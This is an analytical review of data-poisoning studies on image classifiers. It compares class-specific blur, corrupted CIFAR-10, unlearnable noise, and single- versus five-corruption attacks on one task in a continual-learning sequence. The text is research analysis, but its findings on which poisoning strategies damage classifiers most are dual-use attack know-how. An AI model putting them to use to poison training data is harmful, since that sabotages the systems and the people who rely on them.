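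Both test sets show the same objects with about the same amount of blur, and differ only in whether the filter matches the class. A network that recognised objects and was hampered only by blur would have scored about the same on both. When the filter didn't match the class, these networks scored well below the 10% expected from guessing, so the filter was leading them to the wrong class.

In *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*, Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024) repeated both tests and added a third, in which they applied the filter of a randomly chosen class to each test image.

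| Filter on the test pictures | Expected if the network uses only the filter | Sadasivan and colleagues | Kim and Sandoval-Segura |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The picture's own class | 100% | 99.91% | 93.17% |
| The next class | 0% | 2.53% | 6.38% |
| A random class | 10% | not tested | 14.88% |
| None | no clear prediction | 21.34% | 23.25% |

The repeat figures are consistent. A random filter matches the picture's class one time in ten, so the first two results imply an accuracy of about 0.1 × 93.17 + 0.9 × 6.38, or 15.1%, close to the measured 14.88%.

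Kim and Sandoval-Segura's network relied on the filters a little less than the original networks did. They trained for 60 passes through the data, compared with 100 for Sadasivan and colleagues, and used larger batches. They also drew their own filters, two of which may have been hard to tell apart. Their results don't show which of these differences mattered.

Networks will also use class-specific alterations other than blur in place of the object. When every training picture of a class had a single pixel set to a conspicuous value, the network scored 86.33%, 0.86% and 12.41% on the same three tests. When each class had its own coarse grid of added colour, the scores were 99.99%, 0.25% and 10.42%.

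### Ten standard corruptions

All ten of Sadasivan and colleagues' filters blur the image, each slightly differently. Their experiment varies only the kind of blur, so it can't show what happens when one class gets noise, another JPEG compression and a third lower contrast.

A dataset built for a different purpose fills this gap. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, studied shortcuts that get into training data by accident. To create one deliberately, they paired each class of CIFAR-10 with one of ten types of corruption from Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark. They made two versions of this dataset, called Corrupted CIFAR-10:

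- Set 1 uses snow, frost, fog, brightness, contrast, spatter, elastic distortion, JPEG compression, pixelation and saturation.
- Set 2 uses four types of noise and five types of blur, and leaves the tenth type as the original picture.

In the main comparison, 99% of the images in each class had the corruption assigned to that class, and the remaining 1% were split equally among the other nine types. Nam and colleagues also trained networks on data in which the corruption was unrelated to the class.

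| | Corruption unrelated to the class | Corruption tied to the class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set 1 | 80.00% | 22.72% |
| Set 2 | 79.65% | 21.07% |

(Elsewhere in the same paper, the last figure appears as 20.71%, a difference too small to matter.)

This comparison adds the control that the blur experiment lacked. Both training sets contain the same ten types of corruption and differ only in how those types are assigned to classes. The classifier failed when the type of corruption revealed the class, but a network trained on an equally varied mixture reached 80%, so variety can't have caused the failure.

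However, Nam and colleagues measured these accuracies on corrupted test pictures, in which every class appeared equally often with every type of corruption. One test picture in ten therefore had the corruption that the network associated with its class. On the other nine-tenths, the network trained on Set 1 was right only 14.24% of the time. For its overall accuracy to be 22.72%, it must have been right about 99% of the time on the matching tenth. Like the networks trained on blurred pictures, it classified pictures by their corruption, whether or not that gave the right class.

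In a poisoning attack, the test pictures would be clean and the attacker would have no reason to leave any training pictures uncorrupted. *Latent Adversarial Debiasing* (Darlow, Jastrzębski and Storkey, 2020) came closer to those conditions by giving every training picture the Set 1 corruption assigned to its class. An ordinary network then scored 21.49% on test pictures whose corruption was held constant. These test pictures were probably clean CIFAR-10, because the paper's equivalent test for coloured digits used the black-and-white originals. If so, ten standard corruptions did about as much damage as ten random blurring filters.

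Darlow and colleagues also report 12.16% accuracy on test pictures with corruptions unrelated to their class. This figure is harder to interpret because the test pictures may have excluded matching pairs. Their networks scored about 0% on the equivalent test with coloured digits, although a network that used only colour should have been right by chance 10% of the time.

Nam and colleagues built their dataset to study accidents, but it can also serve as evidence about poisoning. Its labels are correct, each class has its own corruption, and an attacker who wanted to ruin CIFAR-10 with a multi-corruption attack would produce nearly the same pictures. Together, the two sets include all five corruptions that Pawlak and colleagues used in MULTIBASE and MULTIBAIT, though neither has all five alone.

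The experiment didn't test giving every class the same corruption, and it didn't include a network trained on clean pictures. So it can't show how much a shared standard corruption would lower accuracy, or how much of the missing 20 points at the 80% level comes from poor picture quality.

#### How strictly the corruption must follow the class

Nam and colleagues varied the share of pictures that had their own class's corruption. The table adds the number of exceptions among the 50,000 training pictures and how much information the corruption gives about the label, calculated as in the previous section.

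| Pictures with their class's corruption | Exceptions | Information about the label | Set 1 | Set 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 2,500 | 2.88 bits | 45.24% | 41.27% |
| 98% | 1,000 | 3.12 bits | 30.21% | 28.29% |
| 99% | 500 | 3.21 bits | 22.72% | 20.71% |
| 99.5% | 250 | 3.26 bits | 17.93% | 17.37% |

Going from 250 exceptions to 2,500 reduces the information the corruption carries about the class by only 12%, but accuracy more than doubles. The course of training helps to explain why. Nam and colleagues found that the loss on pictures with their class's corruption quickly fell to nearly zero. The loss on the exceptions rose at first, as the network learned to rely on the corruption, and started to fall only once the loss on the other pictures was very low. By then most of the remaining training signal came from the exceptions, and the network could reduce their loss only by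 learning something other than the corruption. An attacker who gives a few thousand pictures the wrong corruption therefore does much less damage.

Strength mattered too. The 22.72% for Set 1 comes from the strongest of four severity settings, and the mildest left accuracy at 35.37%.

#### Corruption or object

In another test, Nam and colleagues kept the 99% link but reversed the task, so that the network had to name the corruption and the object was the misleading cue. On Set 1 it scored 98.34%, compared with 99.62% when object and corruption were unrelated. The network learned the corruption in both tasks, and here it hardly relied on the object, even though the object could have predicted almost every training label.

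This result suggests that networks rely on standard corruptions more than on objects, a question that experiments on faces and simple shapes could not settle. But the result is an average over ten corruption types, so one or two may still be hard to learn, and an attacker choosing five could not identify those from the averages.

Accuracy was nearly the same for Set 1, which mixes very different kinds of corruption, and Set 2, which consists almost entirely of variants of noise and blur. Any advantage to an attacker from mixing kinds was too small to show here, although the sets may also have differed in strength. The Set 2 result also confirms that an attack can work when one class is left clean.

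### Faint noise per picture and per class

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) had already reported a similar contrast in *Unlearnable Examples*, using noise too faint to see. They added random noise to every training picture in CIFAR-10, changing each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. The network learned normally when each picture got its own noise, but when all pictures in a class shared one pattern drawn for that class, its accuracy on clean test pictures collapsed after about 15 passes through the training data.

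*Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022) reports that a ResNet-18 still reaches about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each training image has different random noise. When all the images in a class share one fixed random pattern, accuracy falls to about 10%, no better than guessing.

Noise drawn separately for each picture resembles a mixture of corruptions assigned at random, because each picture is altered differently and none of the alterations gives any information about the class. It is therefore not a single-corruption attack. The result agrees with Nam and colleagues' finding that the network could still learn the objects under a mixture of ten corruptions unrelated to the class.

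The network seems to have learned the corruption later in the noise experiment than in Corrupted CIFAR-10. Huang and colleagues note that stopping training at around the 15th pass could largely avoid the effect of class-specific random noise, so the network had evidently learned something about the objects before it came to depend on the noise. With strong, visible corruptions, Nam and colleagues saw the network learn the corruption first. A faint pattern may take longer to learn, which would fit the earlier finding that poisons do more damage when networks learn them faster.

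#### Alterations that differ but still reveal the class

An alteration can differ from picture to picture and still depend on the class. Huang and colleagues' main method, error-minimising noise, computes noise that makes the training loss as small as possible, which leaves the network little to learn from the picture. They made one version with separate noise for each picture and another with one pattern per class.

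| ResNet-18 trained on | Clean pictures | Error-minimising noise per picture | Error-minimising noise per class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | about 95% | 19.93% | 16.42% |
| CIFAR-100 | about 71% | 14.81% | 3.95% |

Noise shared across a class did more damage than noise computed separately for each picture, with all four networks that Huang and colleagues tried on these two datasets. The per-picture noise also did severe damage, unlike random noise. Huang and colleagues describe the per-picture noise as having no explicit correlation with the label, but later experiments by Yu and colleagues suggest a hidden one, since simple linear models could predict the class from the noise alone.

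The autoregressive noise that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues designed makes the link easier to see. For each picture, a program fills the first two rows and columns of a grid with random numbers, then computes each remaining value as a weighted sum of the eight others in a 3-by-3 window. The starting numbers differ for every picture, so no two pictures get the same noise, but all pictures of a class use the same weights. The researchers proved that for each set of weights, some filter outputs exactly zero on noise made with those weights, which lets a small network identify the class. When Kim and Sandoval-Segura applied their three tests to a network trained on this noise, it scored 100%, 0% and 10.40%.

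Class-specific blur works the same way. The filter is constant within a class, but the change it makes to each pixel depends on the picture. Averaging the pictures in a class would reveal a fixed noise pattern but would not directly reveal a filter. The network's accuracy depends on whether it can identify the class from the alteration, which does not require every picture in the class to change identically.

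A larger alteration does not necessarily do more harm. Kim and Sandoval-Segura measured the average distance between clean and altered CIFAR-10 pictures. For class-specific blur, it was at least 3.8 times the distance for any of the six other methods they measured, most of which use faint noise. Yet in ordinary training, the blur was not clearly more harmful than optimised noise. Sadasivan and colleagues list clean test accuracies of 18.48% for their blur and 13.20% to 27.09% for four optimised methods. A shared filter from the same family presumably changes the pictures by a similar distance, but it lowered accuracy by only about four points.

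### Other datasets, newer networks and pretraining

Class-specific blur also causes damage on datasets other than CIFAR-10. Sadasivan and colleagues, and later Kim and Sandoval-Segura, trained ResNet-18 on several blurred datasets, including ImageNet-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. ImageNet-100 contains the first 100 classes of ImageNet, and its larger images require 9-by-9 filters. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

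| Dataset | Clean training, Sadasivan and colleagues | Class-specific blur, Sadasivan and colleagues | Class-specific blur, Kim and Sandoval-Segura |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.66% | 18.48% | 23.25% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.27% | 12.69% | 17.33% |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.66% | 8.96% | 2.68% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 48.14% | 5.98% | not tested |

The two teams' figures differ by up to about six points, which suggests roughly how much the results depend on the filters and training schedule. In every case the network lost most of its accuracy.

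Other network designs also had low accuracy after training on blurred CIFAR-10. Sadasivan and colleagues measured 21.10% for MobileNetV2, 20.47% for EfficientNetV2-S and 24.85% for DeiT. MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetV2-S, like ResNet-18, are convolutional networks, which apply learned filters and so might be unusually sensitive to blurring filters. DeiT is a transformer, which divides the picture into patches and learns how they relate. Its low accuracy suggests that the weakness does not depend on the convolutional design. But all three designs date from 2021 or earlier, and Sadasivan and colleagues ran the comparison with a shared filter only for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

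For current practice, pretraining probably matters more than the design of the poison. Many developers now start from a network already trained on a large collection of pictures and adapt it to their own data, so the network can recognise many objects before it sees any poisoned pictures. When Sadasivan and colleagues adapted a pretrained ResNet-18 to the blurred version of CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 42.42%, compared with 94.19% on clean pictures. Training only the final layer gave 48.22%. Pretraining thus recovered part of the lost accuracy, but class-specific blur still lowered accuracy by more than 50 points when the whole network was adapted.

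Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, examined pretraining more systematically, using five methods that add noise. A ResNet-18 trained on the altered CIFAR-10 pictures with no layers frozen reached 12% to 18% accuracy. When they loaded pretrained weights and froze the first two of its four blocks of layers, it reached 43% to 79%, compared with 90.54% on clean pictures. Autoregressive noise was among the most damaging methods with nothing frozen but the least damaging with those two blocks frozen. Wang and colleagues propose that pretrained early layers respond to the structure of natural pictures and filter out noise that doesn't resemble it.

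That comparison did not include class-specific blur, and the explanation may not apply to it. Blur occurs in ordinary photographs, and layers that respond to edges are likely to pass on how sharp those edges are. Sadasivan and colleagues measured 48.22% with all but the final layer frozen, which is consistent with this. However, they give no figure for clean pictures under the same conditions, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall came from the blur and how much from training only one layer.

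## Which strategy did more damage when one task in a sequence was corrupted?

Pawlak and colleagues report that corrupting one task in a sequence usually does more damage with a single corruption than with a mixture of five. Their results support this well for the classes that the model learns in other tasks, which are the attacker's target. In the poisoned task itself, dividing five corruptions among all the classes often did more damage than blurring them all, as the experiments on whole datasets would suggest. When both kinds of damage are added together, a single corruption did more in most comparisons, though sometimes only slightly more.

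### How the experiment worked

Pawlak and colleagues presented the study at the Conference on Lifelong Learning Agents in 2025. They trained a model on a sequence of tasks with one task corrupted, trained another on the same sequence with every task clean, and compared the two on clean test pictures. They used three datasets:

| Dataset | Sequence of tasks | Poisoned task | Network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
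| CIFAR-10 | five tasks of 2 classes | third | ResNet-32 |
| CIFAR-100 | one task of 50 classes, then five of 10 | fourth | ResNet-32 |
| Tiny ImageNet | one task of 100 classes, then five of 20 | fourth | ResNet-18 |

ResNet-32 has more layers than ResNet-18 but is a much smaller network, designed for the small CIFAR images. Tiny ImageNet images are 64 pixels wide, twice the width of CIFAR images. On CIFAR-10, the model trained for 200 passes through each task's data before moving on to the next task.

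In the results tables, the single corruption is always Gaussian blur, which is also one of the five corruptions in the mixture. On CIFAR-100, the poisoned task has ten classes, so MULTIBASE gives each corruption to two classes and MULTIBAIT gives each to one. On Tiny ImageNet, the class counts double. The CIFAR-10 tables include only BASE and BAIT because a two-class task has too few classes for five corruptions.

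Pawlak and colleagues report accuracy separately for the poisoned task, the earlier tasks and the later tasks. They measure it just after the poisoned task and again at the end of the sequence. The tables give averages over five runs without standard deviations, so it is hard to tell whether a gap of a point or so between two attacks is real.

### Total loss at the end of the sequence

Pawlak and colleagues conclude that multi-corruption attacks are weaker than single-corruption attacks when the share of poisoned classes stays constant. Under that condition, BASE should be compared with MULTIBASE, and BAIT with MULTIBAIT. Both attacks in each pair alter the same number of images. The table shows the change in final accuracy over the whole sequence, in percentage points.

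| Method and dataset | Accuracy without attack | BASE | MULTIBASE | BAIT | MULTIBAIT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LwF, CIFAR-100 | 48.8% | −9.7 | −8.3 | −8.9 | −5.6 |
| LwM, CIFAR-100 | 49.3% | −9.3 | −9.4 | −9.3 | −5.3 |
| EWC, CIFAR-100 | 33.9% | −1.0 | −3.1 | −2.1 | −2.1 |
| LwF, Tiny ImageNet | 41.3% | −11.6 | −1.9 | −6.2 | −4.4 |

BASE, which uses one corruption, did more damage than MULTIBASE in five of these eight comparisons. MULTIBASE did more damage with EWC, and the other two were ties or near ties.

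The evidence that BAIT did more damage than MULTIBAIT is fairly solid. The difference was 3.3 points with LwF on CIFAR-100, 4.0 with LwM and 1.8 on Tiny ImageNet, and BAIT never did less damage.

The comparison of BASE with MULTIBASE is much less consistent. On CIFAR-100, BASE led by 1.4 points with LwF but had no lead with the closely related LwM, so there is no good reason to prefer either attack based on those totals. On Tiny ImageNet, BASE did about six times as much damage as MULTIBASE.

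### Where the damage fell

The totals hide a large difference in which classes suffered. These are the changes in final accuracy for LwF on CIFAR-100:

| | Poisoned task | Earlier tasks | Later tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy without attack | 61.7% | 30.6% | 69.7% |
| BASE | −16.2 | −13.3 | −1.1 |
| MULTIBASE | −33.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| BAIT | −17.4 | −7.1 | −7.4 |
| MULTIBAIT | −14.4 | −3.5 | −4.4 |

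(The earlier-task figures for BASE and MULTIBAIT are worked out from the totals and could be off by 0.1 or 0.2.)

BASE did about four times as much damage to the earlier tasks as MULTIBASE. Even without an attack, the model had forgotten most of what it learned in those tasks and reached only 30.6% accuracy on them. BASE removed about 43% of that accuracy, and MULTIBASE about 10%.

MULTIBASE did twice as much damage as BASE to the poisoned task, and somewhat more to the later tasks. The damage was already present just after the model trained on the poisoned classes, when its accuracy on clean images of those classes was 37.1% under MULTIBASE and 64.4% under BASE, compared with 78.9% without an attack. Sadasivan and colleagues' results on whole datasets show the same ranking.

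The results for LwM are almost the same. The earlier tasks lost 13.0 points under BASE and 4.3 under MULTIBASE, while the poisoned task lost about 15 points under BASE and 33.6 under MULTIBASE. The later tasks lost 0.7 points under BASE and 4.9 under MULTIBASE.

BAIT did more damage than MULTIBAIT to all three groups of classes, with both LwF and LwM. The poisoned classes lost 17.4 points under BAIT and 14.4 under MULTIBAIT, which is surprising because MULTIBAIT gives the network a much better shortcut. The gap is small, but it appears with all three methods and on Tiny ImageNet too.

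#### How the total weights the tasks

The total is the plain average of the six task accuracies. For BASE with LwF, the three earlier tasks, the poisoned task and the two later tasks give

$$\frac{3 \times (-13.3) + (-16.2) + 2 \times (-1.1)}{6} \approx -9.7.$$

The first task contains half of the classes in CIFAR-100, but the average gives it the same weight as a task of ten classes. The three earlier tasks together contain 70% of the classes and receive 50% of the weight, while the poisoned task contains 10% and receives nearly 17%. This weighting favours MULTIBASE because it gives extra weight to the task that MULTIBASE harms most.

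A company using the finished classifier might care more about accuracy over all hundred classes. If the damage to the earlier tasks was spread evenly among them, BASE lowered that accuracy by about 11 points and MULTIBASE by about 6, while BAIT lowered it by roughly 8 and MULTIBAIT by roughly 5. The damage may have been uneven, since the 50 classes of the first task could have lost more or less than the other twenty. Still, the near-tie between BASE and MULTIBASE depends a good deal on which average is used.

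#### Damage outside the poisoned task

Since the supplier described by Pawlak and colleagues cares little about the poisoned classes, a measure of its success should leave them out. The average change over the other five tasks then comes to:

| Method and dataset | BASE | MULTIBASE | BAIT | MULTIBAIT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LwF, CIFAR-100 | −8.4 | −3.4 | −7.2 | −3.8 |
| LwM, CIFAR-100 | −8.1 | −4.5 | −7.7 | −3.4 |
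| EWC, CIFAR-100 | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| LwF, Tiny ImageNet | −9.2 | −1.2 | −4.9 | −3.5 |

By this measure, single corruption is more effective in every comparison with LwF and LwM, usually by a factor of about two. This supports the conclusion more strongly than the totals do, and it breaks the tie between BASE and MULTIBASE under LwM. Those two attacks did the same amount of damage overall, but most of MULTIBASE's was to classes that this attacker doesn't care about.

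Under EWC, by contrast, no attack did much damage to the other tasks. Average accuracy on them at the end of the sequence was within a point of the clean run in all four cases, and slightly higher in three. MULTIBASE's larger total loss under EWC therefore comes entirely from the poisoned task, where accuracy fell by 22.8 points, compared with 10.3 under BASE. Five corruptions would work better for an attacker who wants to spoil the poisoned classes, but the attacker in this study, who wants to harm the other tasks, would have failed with either strategy.

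EWC's accuracy on the earlier tasks was only about 18% even without an attack, so the attacks had little room to lower it. But EWC reached 57.2% on the later tasks, and the attacks didn't harm those either. The effect on later learning seems to depend on the continual-learning method as well as the attack, and on CIFAR-100 only LwF and the closely related LwM showed this effect.

### Larger pictures and more classes

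On Tiny ImageNet, Pawlak and colleagues tested all four attacks with LwF only.

| | Poisoned task | Earlier tasks | Later tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy without attack | 47.3% | 23.0% | 65.9% |
| BASE | −24.0 | −10.5 | −7.3 |
| MULTIBASE | −6.0 | −1.1 | −1.3 |
| BAIT | −13.4 | −5.5 | −3.9 |
| MULTIBAIT | −8.9 | −1.4 | −6.7 |

BASE was the most damaging attack for every group of classes. MULTIBASE had ruined the poisoned classes on CIFAR-100, but on this dataset it reduced accuracy on the poisoned classes by only 6 points. A shared blur did four times as much harm, so class-specific corruptions lacked their usual advantage here, even within the poisoned task.

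MULTIBASE may have been weaker here because each corruption covered four classes instead of two and so gave less information about the label. That can't be the whole explanation, because BASE did more damage even though its blur gave no information about which of the twenty classes a picture belonged to. The four weaker results for MULTIBASE could also reflect how strongly each corruption affects larger pictures. But blur of a given width in pixels should hide less in a larger picture, which makes the damage from BASE even harder to explain.

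The attack had already reduced accuracy on the earlier classes just after the poisoned task, when the clean model scored 39.8% on them and the model attacked with BASE scored 21.2%. At the end of the sequence, the scores were 23.0% and 12.5%. The gap shrank from 18.6 to 10.5 points, but the attacked model had a little over half the clean model's accuracy both times. Training on the later tasks, which were all clean, therefore left the relative damage almost unchanged.

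MULTIBAIT had no effect on the earlier classes just after the poisoned task, and they ended only 1.4 points down. But the later tasks lost 6.7 points, compared with 3.9 under BAIT. This is the clearest exception on Tiny ImageNet to the general pattern that one corruption does more harm. Five corruptions did more damage to the later tasks than one corruption applied to half the classes, though one corruption applied to all the classes did even more.

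MULTIBAIT also did more than twice as much total damage as MULTIBASE on Tiny ImageNet, while altering half as many images. On CIFAR-100, MULTIBASE did more total damage with LwF and LwM. Both attacks use five corruptions, so how the attacker assigns them matters here too.

### Adding corruptions one by one

The tables compare only one corruption with five. Pawlak and colleagues also plotted accuracy loss against the number of corruptions in the BAIT family, using LwF on CIFAR-100. More corruptions meant less damage to both earlier and later tasks.

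This makes it less likely that BAIT's lead over MULTIBAIT is specific to one comparison. With half the classes clean throughout, each added corruption also gives the network more information about the label. So the damage to other tasks fell as the shortcut became more informative, whereas a more informative shortcut did more harm in the experiments on whole datasets.

Pawlak and colleagues say the trend applies to multi-corruption attacks generally, but it does not hold for the later tasks under BASE and MULTIBASE. On those tasks, going from one corruption to five on CIFAR-100 increased the loss from 1.1 to 3.6 points with LwF and from 0.7 to 4.9 points with LwM. These losses are small compared with the damage BASE did to earlier tasks, so the attacker would still choose BASE.

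A more serious weakness is that the tables use only blur as the single corruption. If blur is the most harmful of the five, replacing it with noise or JPEG compression in most classes would weaken the attack regardless of any effect of variety. A fairer test would run BASE once with each of the five corruptions and compare the average with MULTIBASE, and do the same for BAIT and MULTIBAIT. Pawlak and colleagues did run BASE and BAIT with each corruption, and plotted the results for CIFAR-100, but they based their conclusion about variety on the comparison with blur. That comparison shows that this mixture was weaker than blur, but not that mixtures are generally weaker than single corruptions.

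### One blur on all the classes or on half of them

On CIFAR-10, it made an enormous difference whether the attacker blurred both classes of the poisoned task or only one.

| Method | Attack | Poisoned task | Earlier tasks | Later tasks | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LwF | BASE | −10.3 | −3.2 | +1.5 | −2.7 |
| LwF | BAIT | −8.3 | −18.5 | −13.7 | −14.5 |
| LwM | BASE | −11.4 | −4.4 | +1.7 | −3.3 |
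| LwM | BAIT | −9.6 | −16.8 | −12.6 | −13.6 |
| EWC | BASE | −15.8 | +3.4 | +5.5 | +0.4 |
| EWC | BAIT | −3.3 | −7.9 | +0.9 | −3.4 |

BAIT alters half as many images as BASE but did about five times as much total damage with LwF and four times as much with LwM. Nearly all the extra damage was to other tasks, and accuracy on the poisoned classes was slightly higher under BAIT than under BASE.

BAIT affects the two classes in a poisoned task unevenly, and averaging over them hides the difference. Pawlak and colleagues found that, at the end of a poisoned CIFAR-10 sequence, a model almost never predicted the class whose pictures they had corrupted. It predicted the clean class in the same task far too often, which also lowered accuracy on the other classes.

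On the larger datasets, BASE did more damage than BAIT. The total loss from BASE with LwF rose from 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 to 9.7 on CIFAR-100 and 11.6 on Tiny ImageNet, while the loss from BAIT fell from 14.5 to 8.9 to 6.2. Pawlak and colleagues attribute the growth in BASE's damage to the number of classes, both in the poisoned task and in the whole dataset. That is plausible, but the three experiments also differ in other ways. The CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet sequences start with a task containing half of all the classes, unlike the CIFAR-10 sequence. The Tiny ImageNet experiment also uses larger images and a different network. Separating these effects would require an experiment that varied only the size of the poisoned task.

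The CIFAR-100 plots for individual corruptions suggest that the contrast between BASE and BAIT is not limited to blur. Pawlak and colleagues found that BASE mainly harmed earlier tasks, whereas BAIT harmed both earlier and later ones, and concluded that BAIT affects later learning more strongly. On Tiny ImageNet, however, later tasks lost 7.3 points under BASE and 3.9 under BAIT, which contradicts that conclusion.

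Single-corruption attacks can differ more from each other than from their five-corruption counterparts. With one corrupted task, the gap between BASE and BAIT on CIFAR-10 with LwF was 11.8 points. The largest gap in total loss between any single-corruption attack and its five-corruption counterpart was 9.7 points, on Tiny ImageNet, and no such gap exceeded 4 points on CIFAR-100.

### The same corruptions in joint training

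In joint training on CIFAR-100 with the same ten classes poisoned, Pawlak and colleagues found almost no difference between one corruption and five.

| Attack | Accuracy on the ten classes | Change on those classes | Change in the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71.3% | | |
| BASE | 1.0% | −70.3 | −10.7 |
| MULTIBASE | 4.3% | −67.0 | −10.4 |
| BAIT | 36.0% | −35.3 | −5.5 |
| MULTIBAIT | 39.7% | −31.6 | −4.8 |

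A single corruption did slightly more damage than multiple corruptions in both pairs, but these attacks were close to the most damage they could do. If accuracy on the ten poisoned classes fell to zero and nothing else changed, total accuracy would fall by a sixth of 71.3, or 11.9 points. BASE and MULTIBASE both came within 1.5 points of that. If half the ten classes fell to zero, the loss would be about 5.9 points, and BAIT and MULTIBAIT both came close to that. Even a much stronger corruption could have done little more damage, so the near-tie is weak evidence about which strategy is stronger in general.

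None of the four attacks harmed the other ninety classes. Those earlier in the continual-learning sequence gained about 0.7 to 1.6 points, probably because the model rarely assigned a clean test picture to a corrupted class.

Pawlak and colleagues conclude from such comparisons that poisoning has more severe consequences in continual learning than in joint training. This is true of the classes outside the poisoned task, but not generally of total accuracy. Blurring the whole poisoned task lowered total accuracy by 10.7 points in joint training and 9.7 with LwF on CIFAR-100, and by 18.2 and 2.7 points on CIFAR-10. BAIT, however, lowered total accuracy more with LwF than in joint training on both datasets, by 8.9 points versus 5.5 on CIFAR-100 and 14.5 versus 9.3 on CIFAR-10.

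The choice of strategy matters more in continual learning than in joint training. In joint training, under either strategy, the model classifies the corrupted classes poorly and the other classes well. When tasks are learned in sequence, blurring every class of the poisoned task mostly harms performance on earlier tasks, while using five corruptions mostly harms performance on the poisoned task itself.

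### How far the ranking might change

In all the CIFAR-100 comparisons between one corruption and five, the corrupted task was the fourth of six, and those with LwF and LwM used the same weight for the distillation loss, which discourages forgetting. Pawlak and colleagues varied the corrupted task and the distillation weight only for BAIT.

They set the weight of the distillation loss, called λ, to 10 in their main experiments.

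| λ | Change on earlier tasks | Change on later tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −3.1 | −12.6 |
| 10 | −7.1 | −7.4 |

A stronger penalty against forgetting shifted the damage from later tasks to earlier ones but barely changed the average. Over the five tasks that the attacker didn't touch, the mean loss was 6.9 points at λ = 1 and 7.2 at λ = 10. Damage to old classes increased because a model with a stronger penalty retains more of them to begin with and so has more to lose.

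BASE's lead over MULTIBASE comes from the earlier tasks. If its effect on those tasks shrinks at low λ, as BAIT's did, and MULTIBASE continues to do more harm to later tasks, the gap between the two attacks could become much smaller. Confirming this would require running both attacks at several values of λ.

The position of the poisoned task also mattered. When Pawlak and colleagues applied BAIT to each of the five CIFAR-10 tasks in turn, poisoning the first did by far the most damage. A model that started on corrupted data struggled to learn useful features in later tasks. They consider this a minor threat in practice because a company has more control over its first task, or can start from a model it already trusts. It is unknown whether five corruptions would do more or less damage than one in the first task. The first task has no earlier classes to forget, so BASE would lose the main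 advantage it had over MULTIBASE on CIFAR-100.

No independent team appears to have repeated the comparison. The closest later work, *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, is theoretical. It models the contest between an attacker and a defender of a continual learner that relies on a penalty against forgetting. It proves that no defence can succeed if the attacker poisons a fixed proportion of the tasks with noise of unlimited size or with shifts in the pattern to be learned. It treats infrequent attacks, such as one poisoned task in a long sequence, as possibly defensible. The theorem concerns the frequency and strength of attacks, and doesn't settle whether one corruption or several would do more damage in a single attack.

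## Why do the two settings give different answers?

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring accuracy on different classes. Sadasivan and colleagues measured it on the classes they had corrupted, and found class-specific filters far more damaging. Pawlak and colleagues focused mainly on classes the attacker had not corrupted, and found a single blur more damaging. In a single experiment on CIFAR-100, five corruptions did more harm to the poisoned classes, while one blur did more harm to the classes learned earlier.

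It remains unclear why a single corruption does more damage to other tasks than multiple corruptions do, and why a shared blur did more damage even to the poisoned classes on Tiny ImageNet.

### How the experiments differ

| | Whole dataset corrupted | One task in a sequence corrupted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network at the start | Untrained | Already trained on earlier classes |
| Clean classes in the same training data | None | None under BASE and MULTIBASE, half the task under BAIT and MULTIBAIT |
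| Classes on which damage counts | The corrupted ones | Mainly those of other tasks |
| What "several" means | Ten blurring filters from one family | Blur, noise, contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression |
| Classes per corruption | One | One to four |

The experiments on whole datasets started with untrained networks and corrupted every class. They therefore couldn't have shown a network losing earlier learning or becoming less accurate on uncorrupted classes, which is the kind of damage a single blur is especially effective at causing.

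The attack's effect depends heavily on whether training includes clean pictures. Pawlak and colleagues let the model store 2,000 clean pictures and mix them into later training, then blurred both classes of the third CIFAR-10 task. Just after that task, the attack had cut accuracy on the blurred classes from 97.6% to 0.1% but raised accuracy on earlier classes from 84.5% to 93.0%. Blur had become a sign of the new classes, as it does in joint training, so the model no longer misclassified sharp pictures of old classes as new ones. At the end of the sequence, accuracy on the poisoned classes was 0.0%, and the other tasks were unharmed. LwF, which trained on no clean pictures alongside the blurred ones, still reached 39.9% on the poisoned classes but lost some accuracy on earlier ones.

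Clean pictures of other classes thus seem to concentrate the damage on the poisoned classes. The comparison isn't perfect, because the model with stored pictures also trained without LwF's distillation loss. But GDumb, a method that trains only on stored pictures, showed the same pattern. Pawlak and colleagues tested stored pictures only with BASE and BAIT, so it is unknown whether stored pictures would change the ranking of one corruption and five.

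The two comparisons also differ in what they vary. When Sadasivan and colleagues replaced their shared filter with ten others from the same family, the average strength of the attack hardly changed. Blur, noise and low contrast are different kinds of damage, so when Pawlak and colleagues replaced blur with the mixture, they changed the attack's strength, the direction in which it altered the pictures, and the information it gave about the class at the same time.

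Pawlak and colleagues do not explain why one corruption beat five. Their only hypothesis, about BAIT and BASE, is that a false link between blur and class impairs later learning more than a uniform change in the images does. The four explanations below are therefore conjectures, checked against results that were not collected to test them.

### Blur may simply be the strongest of the five

If blur does more harm than the other four corruptions, replacing some of the blur with them weakens the attack, even if variety itself has no effect. In the simplest version of this explanation, each corrupted class contributes its share of the damage, so MULTIBASE does as much harm as the average of five BASE attacks, each using a different corruption.

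The published figures allow a rough check. With LwF on CIFAR-100, blur cost the earlier tasks 13.3 points and the mixture cost them 3.2. For the average of five corruptions to be 3.2 when blur's share is 13.3, the other four must average

$$\frac{5 \times 3.2 - 13.3}{4} \approx 0.7 \text{ points}.$$

With LwM, the same calculation gives 2.1 points, so the other four corruptions would have to be almost harmless to earlier tasks. That is possible but surprising for corruptions as disruptive as heavy noise. On Tiny ImageNet, simple dilution can't explain the result. The mixture lowered accuracy on earlier tasks by 1.1 points, less than a fifth of blur's 10.5-point drop, so the other four corruptions would have to improve accuracy by an average of 1.3 points.

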